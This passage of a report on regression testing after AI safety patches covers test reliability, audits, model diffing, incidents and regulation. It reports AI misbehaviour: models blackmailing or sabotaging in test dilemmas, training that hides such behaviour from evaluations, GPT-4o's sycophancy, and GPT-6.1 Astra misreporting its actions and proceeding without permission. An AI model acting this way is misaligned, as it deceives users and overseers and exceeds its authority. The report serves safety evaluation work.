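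The method needs a reliable automatic score and many prompts. Richter and colleagues say it is not designed to detect highly isolated changes, such as a hidden phrase that makes a model misbehave. It could therefore also miss a patch that breaks one narrow refusal.

### Inconsistent answers

Testing a model only once per prompt can make it look more reliable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into sets of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

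A model that refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time has a 46% chance of complying at least once in 20 tries, but an evaluation that sends the request once will usually record a pass.

Inconsistency between runs also causes flips unrelated to a patch. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on satellite images, ran 226 of its questions three times on each model. The six leading models gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 11 to 28 questions, and GPT-6 Luna did so on 100. On average, two runs would therefore disagree on about 3% of questions for the most consistent model and 29% for GPT-6 Luna. A developer of a model like GPT-6 Luna could see dozens of negative flips between two runs of the same version.

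Running each prompt several times helps with both problems. If a model refused a prompt in all ten tries before an update but only seven of ten after it, that drop is a warning that a single try would miss 70% of the time. The company should still treat the tries for one prompt as a group in its statistics, because 100 tries of one prompt give little information about other prompts.

### The wearing out of a reused suite

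An evaluation becomes less informative as developers use it to choose between patches. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good variants of a patch, and their scores vary by chance with a standard error of 0.77 points. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring variant, that variant's score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Testing it on new prompts would reveal the overestimate, which the developer will miss if it keeps using the old ones.

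Training on examples that resemble the test does more damage. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how Anthropic's Claude models behave in fictional dilemmas where they could, for instance, blackmail an engineer or sabotage research. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with more data.

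The improvement did not carry over to separate automated audits, which tested the model in other kinds of situations. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained partly on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

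A dataset with a different format, conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, produced the same improvement on the test with about 1/28 of the data. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on an older version of the audit.

A developer fixing how a model refuses weapons requests would naturally train on prompts like those that exposed the fault. Kutasov and colleagues accept direct training for narrow problems, such as one specific jailbreak. But after such training, a high score on similar prompts is weak evidence about the model's wider behaviour, so the developer also needs test prompts that it did not use to train the model or choose patches.

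### Small subsets of a large benchmark

Larger evaluations detect smaller drops, but they cost more to run. Researchers have tried to reduce the cost by choosing a few items that predict the full score. According to *Scales++* (2025), an earlier method, tinyBenchmarks, chose such items using results from 319 models, and its estimates were within 2 points of the full score on average. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the ones already known. Half of its predictions are off by more than 4.6 points.

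Errors of this size may be acceptable for comparing very different models, but they are larger than many regressions. These methods also rely on a new model's strengths and weaknesses following the pattern of earlier models. A patch can break that pattern, as when the toxicity patch damaged Aya-23's knowledge of computer security far more than its mathematics. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of the field, includes only methods for recovering a full score, a ranking or a choice of model. A subset can be accurate for all three purposes and still omit the items that a model newly fails after a patch.

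Kübler and colleagues built a subset of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for detecting degradation. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the full test ten times with a little randomness in its answers, then removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong, reasoning that these were unlikely to flip. This cut the test from 12,032 questions to 6,807. For two compressed versions of the model, the subset kept 2,116 of 2,472 flips (86%) and 1,662 of 1,864 (89%).

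These counts include flips in both directions, so they do not give the share of regressions found. The method also has a serious drawback for safety testing. If a model refuses a weapons request in all ten runs, the method removes that request from the test, even though the company needs to detect the loss of such a refusal. The method is better suited to finding small general losses than to protecting behaviours that should never fail.

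Sheng and Lu tried to predict which individual answers would flip, using signals such as the new model's confidence. They ranked the answers by risk and examined the top 10%. In three examples, the top 10% under the better of two signals included 40%, 31% and 29% of the negative flips (answers that went from right to wrong). In the third example, ranking by confidence found none. The best signal varied with the task and the update, and the researchers chose the signals after seeing the results. A company that used such a ranking to choose which responses to review would miss most regressions.

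### Automated audits and internal comparison

All these methods need someone to choose a behaviour to measure, while automated audits look for problems more broadly. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one AI model tests the target model in many invented situations, and another scores the transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. Automated audits by Kutasov and colleagues revealed problems that the original test no longer showed. But Anthropic cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

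Researchers have also tested auditing agents on models with planted problems. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes earlier work in which such agents uncovered a model's hidden goal and other worrying behaviour. Finding a planted problem shows that an audit can work, but an accidental side effect of a patch may be harder to recognize. No study found so far reports the share of regressions from a series of safety patches that an automated audit detects.

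Another approach, called model diffing, compares the internal activity of two versions of a model. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a network that learns a shared list of features to describe the activity of both versions. A feature that appears in only one version may point to a new or lost behaviour. The developer can read the text that activates the feature and write an evaluation for the behaviour it suggests.

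Model diffing is attractive because researchers don't have to know in advance what to look for. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests, as a hypothetical example, that it could have flagged the flattering GPT-4o update before release. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that training on a narrow topic leaves signs in a model's activations that researchers can interpret. However, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) finds that existing crosscoders miss subtle changes from fine-tuning, and proposes a more sensitive version.

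No study found so far measures how many known regressions internal comparison detects across a series of safety patches, and the same is true of audits. A small internal difference also doesn't show that a model is safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that Mistral's refusal direction barely changed, yet the model still complied with many harmful requests.

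## Faulty updates to deployed models and the rules for re-testing them

Developers have released some harmful updates to existing products because no evaluation measured the behaviour that had changed, and others even though someone had noticed a problem. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, involved both failures, and OpenAI has described it in unusual detail.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

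OpenAI builds a major update from many small adjustments to training, which it often tests separately and then combines into one model. In this update, the company wanted to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

One change added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

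A simplified example shows how two changes can each pass a test alone but fail together. Suppose an honest response scores 1.0 on the main reward signal and 0.4 on each of two new signals, while a flattering response scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on each new one. If only one new signal is added and supplies 30% of the total reward, the honest response wins by 0.82 to 0.69. If both are added and each supplies 30%, the main signal's share falls to 40% and the flattering response wins by 0.78 to 0.64, a reversal that only a test of the combined model could reveal.

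OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

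None of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had not asked its hands-on testers to look for sycophancy either, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style.

The A/B test was a weak check on this particular fault because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage. The new reward signal had trained the model to earn good ratings, and a model that had learned to please users would probably do well on such a test.

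OpenAI weighed the favourable numbers against the testers' doubts and released the update. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and the company began the rollback on Monday, April 28. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to consider blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence is a rough measure or the judgement of its staff. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to consider an early trial with volunteers, and to announce even subtle updates.

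Adding the missing evaluation would fill a gap in the test suite, but it would not prevent OpenAI from repeating the mistake of overruling its testers when they raise concerns about some other behaviour. Still, hindsight may make the testers' warning look stronger than it was. OpenAI does not report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot estimate how many good updates a tester's veto would block.

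### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce long delays. Its tests had detected slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the lower intelligence. It reversed the change on April 7.

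On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had made earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Kim and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, in which faults hide one another. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. A test that resumed an old session and continued for several turns might have caught the bug if it ran without the display change.

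The third change is the most relevant to deciding which tests to run. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually to 100 words in a final response. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. During the later investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

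Here a broader set of evaluations detected a drop that a narrower set missed. Anthropic does not give the size of either set or any error margins. Running many evaluations will show some drops by chance, but the same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Anthropic now runs a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, which is close to retest-all for this kind of patch. It also plans a trial period and a gradual rollout for any change that might reduce intelligence.

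The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. InfoQ (2026) reports a Reddit user's warning that falling quality is obvious in a conversation but can go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later. When no person reads each response, complaints are therefore a poor substitute for tests.

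### Old instructions, server bugs and goblins

Grok's extremist statements in July 2025 followed a change to the code that supplied its instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of July 7 brought deprecated instructions back into use and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and said it was publishing the new system prompt. xAI would probably have found the fault before release if it had compared the complete set of instructions reaching Grok with the approved version, whereas an evaluation of the model alone would have missed it.

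A product can also get worse when nobody has patched the model. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses, according to an Anthropic postmortem that Willison quotes. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problem. Developers who test only after patches won't be looking for such faults between patches, so they also need to run some evaluations regularly on the live service.

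Other faults grow too slowly to make a model fail any single comparison. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and similar creatures increasingly often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not seem alarming at the time. No evaluation score fell sharply. Users and employees noticed the habit, and a larger increase with GPT-5.4 led to a fuller investigation.

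The investigators found that much of the habit came from "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The reward signal for this personality had favoured responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the investigators checked. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions also increased without the prompt. The company thinks later training on responses the model had generated spread the habit further.

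OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. The habit returned in that model, and OpenAI added an instruction against it to Codex, its programming agent. A fix to one model may therefore not reach the next if that one is already in training. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but a habit of flattery or unsafe advice could spread in the same way. Comparing word use with a fixed baseline might have revealed the trend earlier, if someone had thought to check it.

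### An early study of silent updates

Developers wrote most of these accounts about their own products. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) reports independent tests of five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. These models are long out of date, so the figures are of historical interest.

The researchers asked each model to label 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub as toxic or non-toxic. They used four prompts and treated each pairing of an older model with a newer one as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the comparisons. One update raised accuracy on the comments by an average of 11.8 points but lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8.

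The effect also depended on the customer's prompt. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on the comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two examples. Customers who used the model under its general name received such updates without notice. A provider that tests an update with only one prompt could easily miss harm to customers who use a different one.

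On the GitHub discussions, 90% of the negative flips were cases where the newer model let toxic text through, although only 42.5% of the discussions were toxic. Across the study, 63.8% of negative flips occurred on items where the model seemed completely confident, giving the same answer in 20 runs, so checking only uncertain answers would have missed most of them. The researchers recommend setting pass marks for groups of similar items, rather than for single answers or the whole test.

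### A cancelled release and the cases nobody reports

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less lazy but had become worse at being honest about what it had or had not done, and that it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized scope and the other on reporting its actions.

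Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult. The new model would have scored better on an evaluation of persistence alone. In 2025, OpenAI used its deception evaluations more to track progress than to block releases. It later promised to treat deception as a reason to block a release. The cancellation fits that promise, although the reports do not say that the promise led to it.

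Faulty updates rarely become public. Companies choose what to disclose, and they have the strongest reason to explain faults that users have already noticed. If staff stop a bad update before release, outsiders usually don't hear about it. A developer with five known failures might have stopped five other bad updates or 500, so outsiders cannot tell from the public record what share of regressions its tests catch.

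The known failures are also an unrepresentative sample of faults. Millions of people can notice flattery or strange metaphors, but few will notice that a model has become slightly more willing to help with a weapon. The lack of public reports about broken refusals is therefore weak evidence that patches leave refusals intact.

### When company frameworks require new tests

The largest developers publish frameworks that set out when they assess a model for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. An update that only made a model flattering would normally fall outside these frameworks.

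Anthropic used to count changes to a model cumulatively, so many small updates could together trigger a new assessment. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company compared a model with the last one that had been fully assessed. A new assessment was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in method, or after six months' worth of further training and similar improvements had accumulated.

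Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February and relies on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Between reports, it adds an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Since April, according to Anthropic, a trust that oversees the company's mission has also been able to request an external review of the reports. A scheduled report can cover many small patches together, but the schedule does not require Anthropic to repeat a particular set of evaluations after each patch.

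Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release. It reassesses an existing model if a significant change in deployment makes earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards inapplicable, or if an incremental update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The framework has no rule for adding up small updates, so 20 patches could each be too small to trigger a new assessment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI planned to revise these rules.

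Google DeepMind has also moved away from numerical triggers. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version calls for a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The company decides what counts as meaningful or material.

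Most of these triggers depend on a gain in capability, so they would miss a patch that makes a model more dangerous by weakening its refusals, as harmless training did in the experiments by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. OpenAI's condition about safeguards could catch such a patch, but only if someone had already found that the safeguards no longer worked.

### What system cards repeat for minor versions

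System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, show some of the tests that developers repeat. Minor versions often get a short supplement to an earlier card. For example, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This description does not replace new test results, because the same measures can work less well on a changed model. For the October 2025 patch to GPT-5, OpenAI published scores from before and after the change.

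Changes to the tests can make such comparisons harder. In September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. It had since updated some of its alignment evaluations, so it also reported Astra's results on the new versions. Without those results, readers could not have known whether a difference in scores came from the models or the tests.

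On the same day, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had run the evaluations with the wrong configuration. A mistake like this in a baseline can create a false regression or hide a real one. A developer that relies on a fixed baseline therefore needs to keep both the old model and its scores, so that it can run a corrected or updated test on both versions.

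### Updated models under EU and US state law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report when they have reason to believe that a change, such as further training, has materially undermined this explanation. If they make such a change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the updated model.

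Under this rule, small changes can add up, because the developer has to ask whether the original explanation still holds for the current model. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves. Between updates, a developer could still make small patches without a full assessment if it judged each one immaterial and never considered them together.

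California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law does not define a substantial modification, but it requires the largest developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

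SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. But the law has no similar rule for adding up changes in behaviour. A developer that compares each patch only with the previous version might never reach its own threshold for a substantial modification, even if the combined changes since the last reported version would exceed it. The law focuses on disclosure and does not specify which evaluations to repeat.

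New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law. It uses a similar test of substantial modification, so it leaves much the same gap for a series of small patches.

Developers have started to write documents specifically for these rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has sections on model reporting, incident response and changes to the framework itself. OpenAI says the document explains how its practices align with California's law and the EU code, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

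### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more specific system for medical devices that use AI. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer therefore chooses the tests and pass marks before it knows how the updated device will perform. For example, the manufacturer of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it with images from new scanners. The plan would specify the test images and the minimum share of strokes the software must detect.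 If a retrained version fell below that minimum, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

The FDA asks manufacturers to compare the device after each change with the device before any changes, consider how one change affects another, and describe the combined effect of all the changes. For a company with 20 safety patches, this would include checking whether any patch interferes with another.

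Small changes outside a plan can also add up. For devices cleared through 510(k), the FDA's most common route, the agency's guidance tells manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version the FDA last cleared, even if they have made other changes since. A series of changes that each seemed minor can therefore eventually require a new application.

A chat model is harder to fit into this system. A medical device has a defined purpose, and its manufacturer can foresee many of the changes it will need. People use a chat model for almost anything, and its safety patches often respond to faults that nobody expected. A plan written in advance could specify tests for known behaviours, such as refusing requests for help with weapons, but not for unforeseen ones.

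## Choosing what to re-test after each patch

In ordinary software, an engineer can skip a test after showing that it never runs the changed code. The company can use the same argument for a few kinds of patch. For the rest, it has to weigh the effort of re-testing against the risk of skipping it, and any testing schedule for its 20 patches is an inference from evidence on software and edited models.

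### Patches that allow safe selection

Weight edits, learned prefixes and system prompts can affect every response, so safe selection after any of these patches means re-running all 60 evaluations. This is the same as retest-all, plus the work of the selection analysis.

*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* describes the same problem in robots that carry out a task by running separately trained skills in order: reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. A developer who retrains one skill cannot tell from the code which tasks will still work, so they have to measure how many regressions a test selection method misses.

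One study compared selection methods on 48 updates. One method tested only the new skill by itself, and another tested the whole task. Each agreed with the reference verdict on 75% of the updates. A combined method that tested the whole task only in close cases agreed on 81.25% and needed half as much testing as the whole-task method. The difference is only three updates (39 against 36), so the ranking is uncertain. The whole-task method sometimes disagreed with the reference verdict partly because it allowed drops of up to five percentage points, while the reference verdict counted even a tie as a regression.

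The robots do have one advantage over a chat model, because a task that never uses the retrained skill needs no new test. A filter can give the company a similar advantage if the filter reads only the user's prompt, always makes the same decision about the same prompt, and changes nothing when it flags nothing. If such a filter flags prompts in seven of the 60 evaluations, the company runs those seven and skips the other 53. A developer can also select tests this way for an edit stored in a separate memory, as in GRACE, if the developer can record which prompts activate the edit.

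The guarantee is weaker when the filter also reads the model's responses, because these vary from run to run. It is also weaker for evaluations that simulate a conversation, where later prompts depend on earlier responses.

### Minimal, random and delayed testing

Minimization suits weight edits even less than safe selection does. It picks the smallest set of tests that exercises the change, and if a patch changes one matrix, any single prompt is enough. An arithmetic question could therefore be the only test run after a patch against weapons requests.

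Random subsets are useful for estimating an average score but less useful for finding failures. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tasks from ten benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, 27.4% of the tasks in a random fifth exposed a failure, compared with 53.0% in the fifth that another model rated hardest.

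These failures aren't necessarily regressions, though. An agent that fails a hard task after an update probably failed it before. A plain request for weapons instructions that a model has always refused would probably count as easy, so ranking by difficulty would put it near the end of the list, even though the company needs to know if the model stops refusing it.

Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for small subsets of benchmark tasks that developers could run after each update to a programming agent (*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*). The best simple method grouped tasks by whether the agent had passed them before and drew at random from each group. With 5% or 10% of the tasks, its error in the overall score reached 14% for a typical draw and 35% for the worst one. The researchers then chose the tasks on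 which the agent's recorded steps were most typical of each group. With 10% of the tasks, this kept the median error below 5% and cut the amount of text processed by about 90%.

The method needs results from a recent full run, so it can reduce testing between full runs but not replace them. An error of 5% would also hide many of the regressions in the patching experiments. Typical tasks are also unlikely to reveal a rare failure.

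Testing several patches together saves as many runs as testing each patch on a subset of the evaluations. Running all 60 evaluations after every fourth patch takes 300 runs a year instead of 1,200, and small losses can add up to a measurable one between tests.

An engineer who finds a faulty change in ordinary software can often remove it and keep the later ones, but in sequential editing, later patches may build on a faulty one before the company finds it. There may also be no single faulty patch, because each one may do only slight damage or cause harm only in combination with earlier ones.

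### Tests that seem related to the patch

Running the evaluations closest to the patch makes intuitive sense, and the editing experiments often found damage to neighbouring prompts. *PatchBench* (2026) applies this idea to repairs that alter a model's internal activity while it runs. It tests whether a repair also works on close variants of the harmful prompt, such as paraphrases, changes of format and translations, and whether the model still behaves normally on harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. Without these checks, a developer could approve a patch that blocks only one sentence, or one that blocks a whole topic.

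But a patch can also damage a model's answers on topics that look unrelated. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected the mistakes of small language models one at a time. After they corrected an error on a question about research methods, the model wrongly labeled two questions about losing weight quickly as not duplicates.

More than 95% of the corrections to the FLAN-T5 models worked at first, but after a series of corrections by ordinary fine-tuning, the models still answered only 67% to 83% of the corrected questions correctly. This is a good reason to re-test every earlier correction after each new patch.

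In a second paper, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) measured how well similarity predicts forgetting. They fine-tuned copies of the open model OLMo-1B on different tasks and recorded how much worse each copy became at predicting passages of its original training text. They compared the tasks with the passages by wording, by the model's internal representations and by the weight changes each would cause. None of these measures of similarity had a correlation with forgetting stronger than 0.1, positive or negative.

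Records of past forgetting were much more useful. For each new task, the researchers measured forgetting on just 30 examples and used patterns from earlier tasks to predict it for the rest. In one test, these predictions had an F1 score of 58 out of 100, compared with 6.4 for guessing. F1 combines the share of forgotten examples that were flagged with the share of flagged examples that had been forgotten.

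Performance also tended to drop on the same examples, whatever the model was learning. In the OLMo models, a simple formula that gave each example a fixed fragility and each task a fixed strength explained more than half of the variation in these drops. A developer could therefore benefit from keeping a list of fragile examples to re-test, although the patterns were more complicated in newer and more capable models.

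The company's 20 patches would provide few records. It could make practice patches on copies of the model, but running all 60 evaluations on 50 patched copies would take 3,000 runs, as many as two and a half years of retest-all. It would do better to use similarity to add tests, especially new prompts close to the patch, but not to skip others.

### Severity, rotation and running everything

Ranking by severity helps the company catch the most damaging failures. If it has time for only 15 evaluations, checking that the model still refuses weapons requests matters more than catching a few arithmetic errors. But severe failures are not necessarily likely, and people can rank only the harms they have thought of. If the company always runs the same 15 evaluations, it will miss any damage that only the other 45 can detect.

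Rotation works without predicting what a patch will damage. Running a different 15 of the 60 evaluations after each patch takes the same compute as running all 60 after every fourth patch, and the average wait for any given evaluation is the same. Rotation finds widespread damage sooner, though, because a quarter of the evaluations run immediately after each patch.

| Policy | Runs over 20 patches | Longest wait for an evaluation after a patch |
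|---|---|---|
| All 60 after every patch | 1,200 | None |
| All 60 after every fourth patch | 300 | 3 patches |
| The 15 most severe | 300 | The other 45 never run |
| The 15 that seem most related | 300 | No limit |
| Rotation, 15 at a time | 300 | 3 patches |

Retest-all is best when test runs need few resources or when nobody can predict the damage. For example, neither severity nor similarity would have predicted the loss in computer security after Arif and colleagues gave Aya-23 a toxicity patch.

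### Recomputing all patches from the original model

The company can also compute all the patches together from the original model, so that no patch starts from a model damaged by an earlier one. For edits to a single layer, the batch-equivalent rule in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* gives the same result without restarting from the original model each time.

The same mathematics makes it easy to withdraw a patch. The combined change is Δ = *BA*⁻¹, where *A* and *B* are running totals with a separate term for each edit. To withdraw patch 7, the company subtracts that patch's terms from both totals and computes Δ again, so it has to keep the key and residual of every edit. For example, in a layer with one weight, where every key, every residual and the old-knowledge term equal 1, three edits give a change of 3/4. Withdrawing one gives 2/3, the same as if the company had made only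 the other two.

Other kinds of patch are harder to combine. Averaging separately trained prefixes failed in the three-patch experiment. Training a single prefix on examples of all three faults would more closely resemble batch editing.

Recomputing also requires a full test run, because it replaces every repair. If the company recomputed after every patch, it would need the same 1,200 runs as retest-all. It could instead recompute only when a full run is already due.

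### Published proposals and their tests

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, published in January 2026, proposes a frozen suite of checks on facts, policy, privacy and bias. When testers discover a new attack on the model, they add it to the suite as a permanent test. The amount of testing depends on the size of the change. A new model provider might require the full suite and a fresh search for attacks, while a minor prompt change might need only part of the suite and some monitoring.

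Small changes can do more harm than this scheme assumes, as Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude's messages did. The framework has not yet been evaluated empirically across several organizations, as its author acknowledges, and it sets no pass marks.

*CASPER* divides the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified into 52 or 60 groups, each containing problems on which the agent behaves similarly. After a change to the model or prompt, it runs a few problems from each group and uses the results to rank the groups by their risk of regression. Researchers have tested it only on programming agents, with two changes of model and two changes of prompt. One new prompt raised the share of solved problems from 37.8% to 62.4%, yet 12 of the 60 groups got worse. Some of these losses may be noise, because many groups had only five problems and one extra failure was enough to count as a regression.

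*CASPER* found the regressed groups sooner than a random order did. With one problem from each group, it scored 8% to 34% higher than the random order on early detection. With four problems from each group, it scored 37% to 46% higher, but the first step then used 208 to 240 of the 500 problems, which is a large part of the testing that the method is meant to avoid.

None of these experiments follows a model through a series of safety patches or checks whether refusals survive.

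### A schedule for the 20 patches

A mixed schedule can test the most important behaviours after every patch and the rest of the suite over time. Suppose the company always runs 12 of its 60 evaluations. Seven cover severe harms, such as help with weapons or encouragement of self-harm. Four cover earlier repairs, and one tests for collapse by measuring perplexity on a short text and checking a few generated replies.

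Each of the four repair evaluations holds the prompts for up to five patches, which is enough for all 20. The company scores each repair separately against its own fixed baseline.

The other 48 evaluations rotate, 12 at a time. After patches 10 and 20, the company runs all 60, and it can use these occasions to recompute the patches from the original model. The total is

18 × (12 + 12) + 2 × 60 = 552 runs,

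compared with 1,200 for retest-all. If each evaluation has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company can expect about 28 false alarms a year instead of 60.

After a filter patch that allows safe selection, the company can skip any of the 12 always-run evaluations that passed on the previous version and in which the filter flags nothing. It still has to run the 12 evaluations due in the rotation, because it did not run them on the previous version and they may reveal damage from earlier patches.

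### When to promote an evaluation

The company can also use cost to decide whether an evaluation belongs in the always-run group. Let *p* be the chance that a patch causes a regression in the behaviour, *L* the loss for each patch interval that the regression goes unnoticed, and *m* the number of patches in a full rotation. In a four-patch rotation, the test may come 0, 1, 2 or 3 patches after the regression, so the average delay is 1.5 patches. In general, the average delay is (*m* − 1)/2 patches.

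Suppose *p* is 2% and *L* is $200,000. The delay then costs an average of 0.02 × 1.5 × $200,000 = $6,000 per patch. Promotion removes this cost but adds three quarters of a run per patch, because the evaluation already runs once every four patches. It therefore pays if one run costs less than $6,000/0.75 = $8,000. The general rule is to promote an evaluation if the cost of a run is below

*pLm*/2.

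| Chance of regression per patch | Loss per patch interval | Patches per rotation | Cost of delay per patch | Promote if a run costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200,000 | 4 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| 0.5% | $200,000 | 4 | $1,500 | $2,000 |
| 2% | $10,000 | 4 | $300 | $400 |
| 2% | $200,000 | 8 | $14,000 | $16,000 |

The full runs after patches 10 and 20 shorten the waits slightly. If the rotation restarts after patch 10, the average delay is 1.25 patches and the limit in the first row falls to about $7,400.

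This rule can favor running every evaluation over the mixed schedule. If all 48 rotating evaluations had the values in the first row, the company would save 648 runs a year but lose an expected $4.8 million through late discovery. Running everything would be cheaper unless a run cost more than about $7,400. If a run costs $500, the simple rule keeps an evaluation in the rotation only when *pL* is below $250, which at a 2% chance means a loss below $12,500 per patch interval. The cost of a run should include the staff time spent on false alarms.

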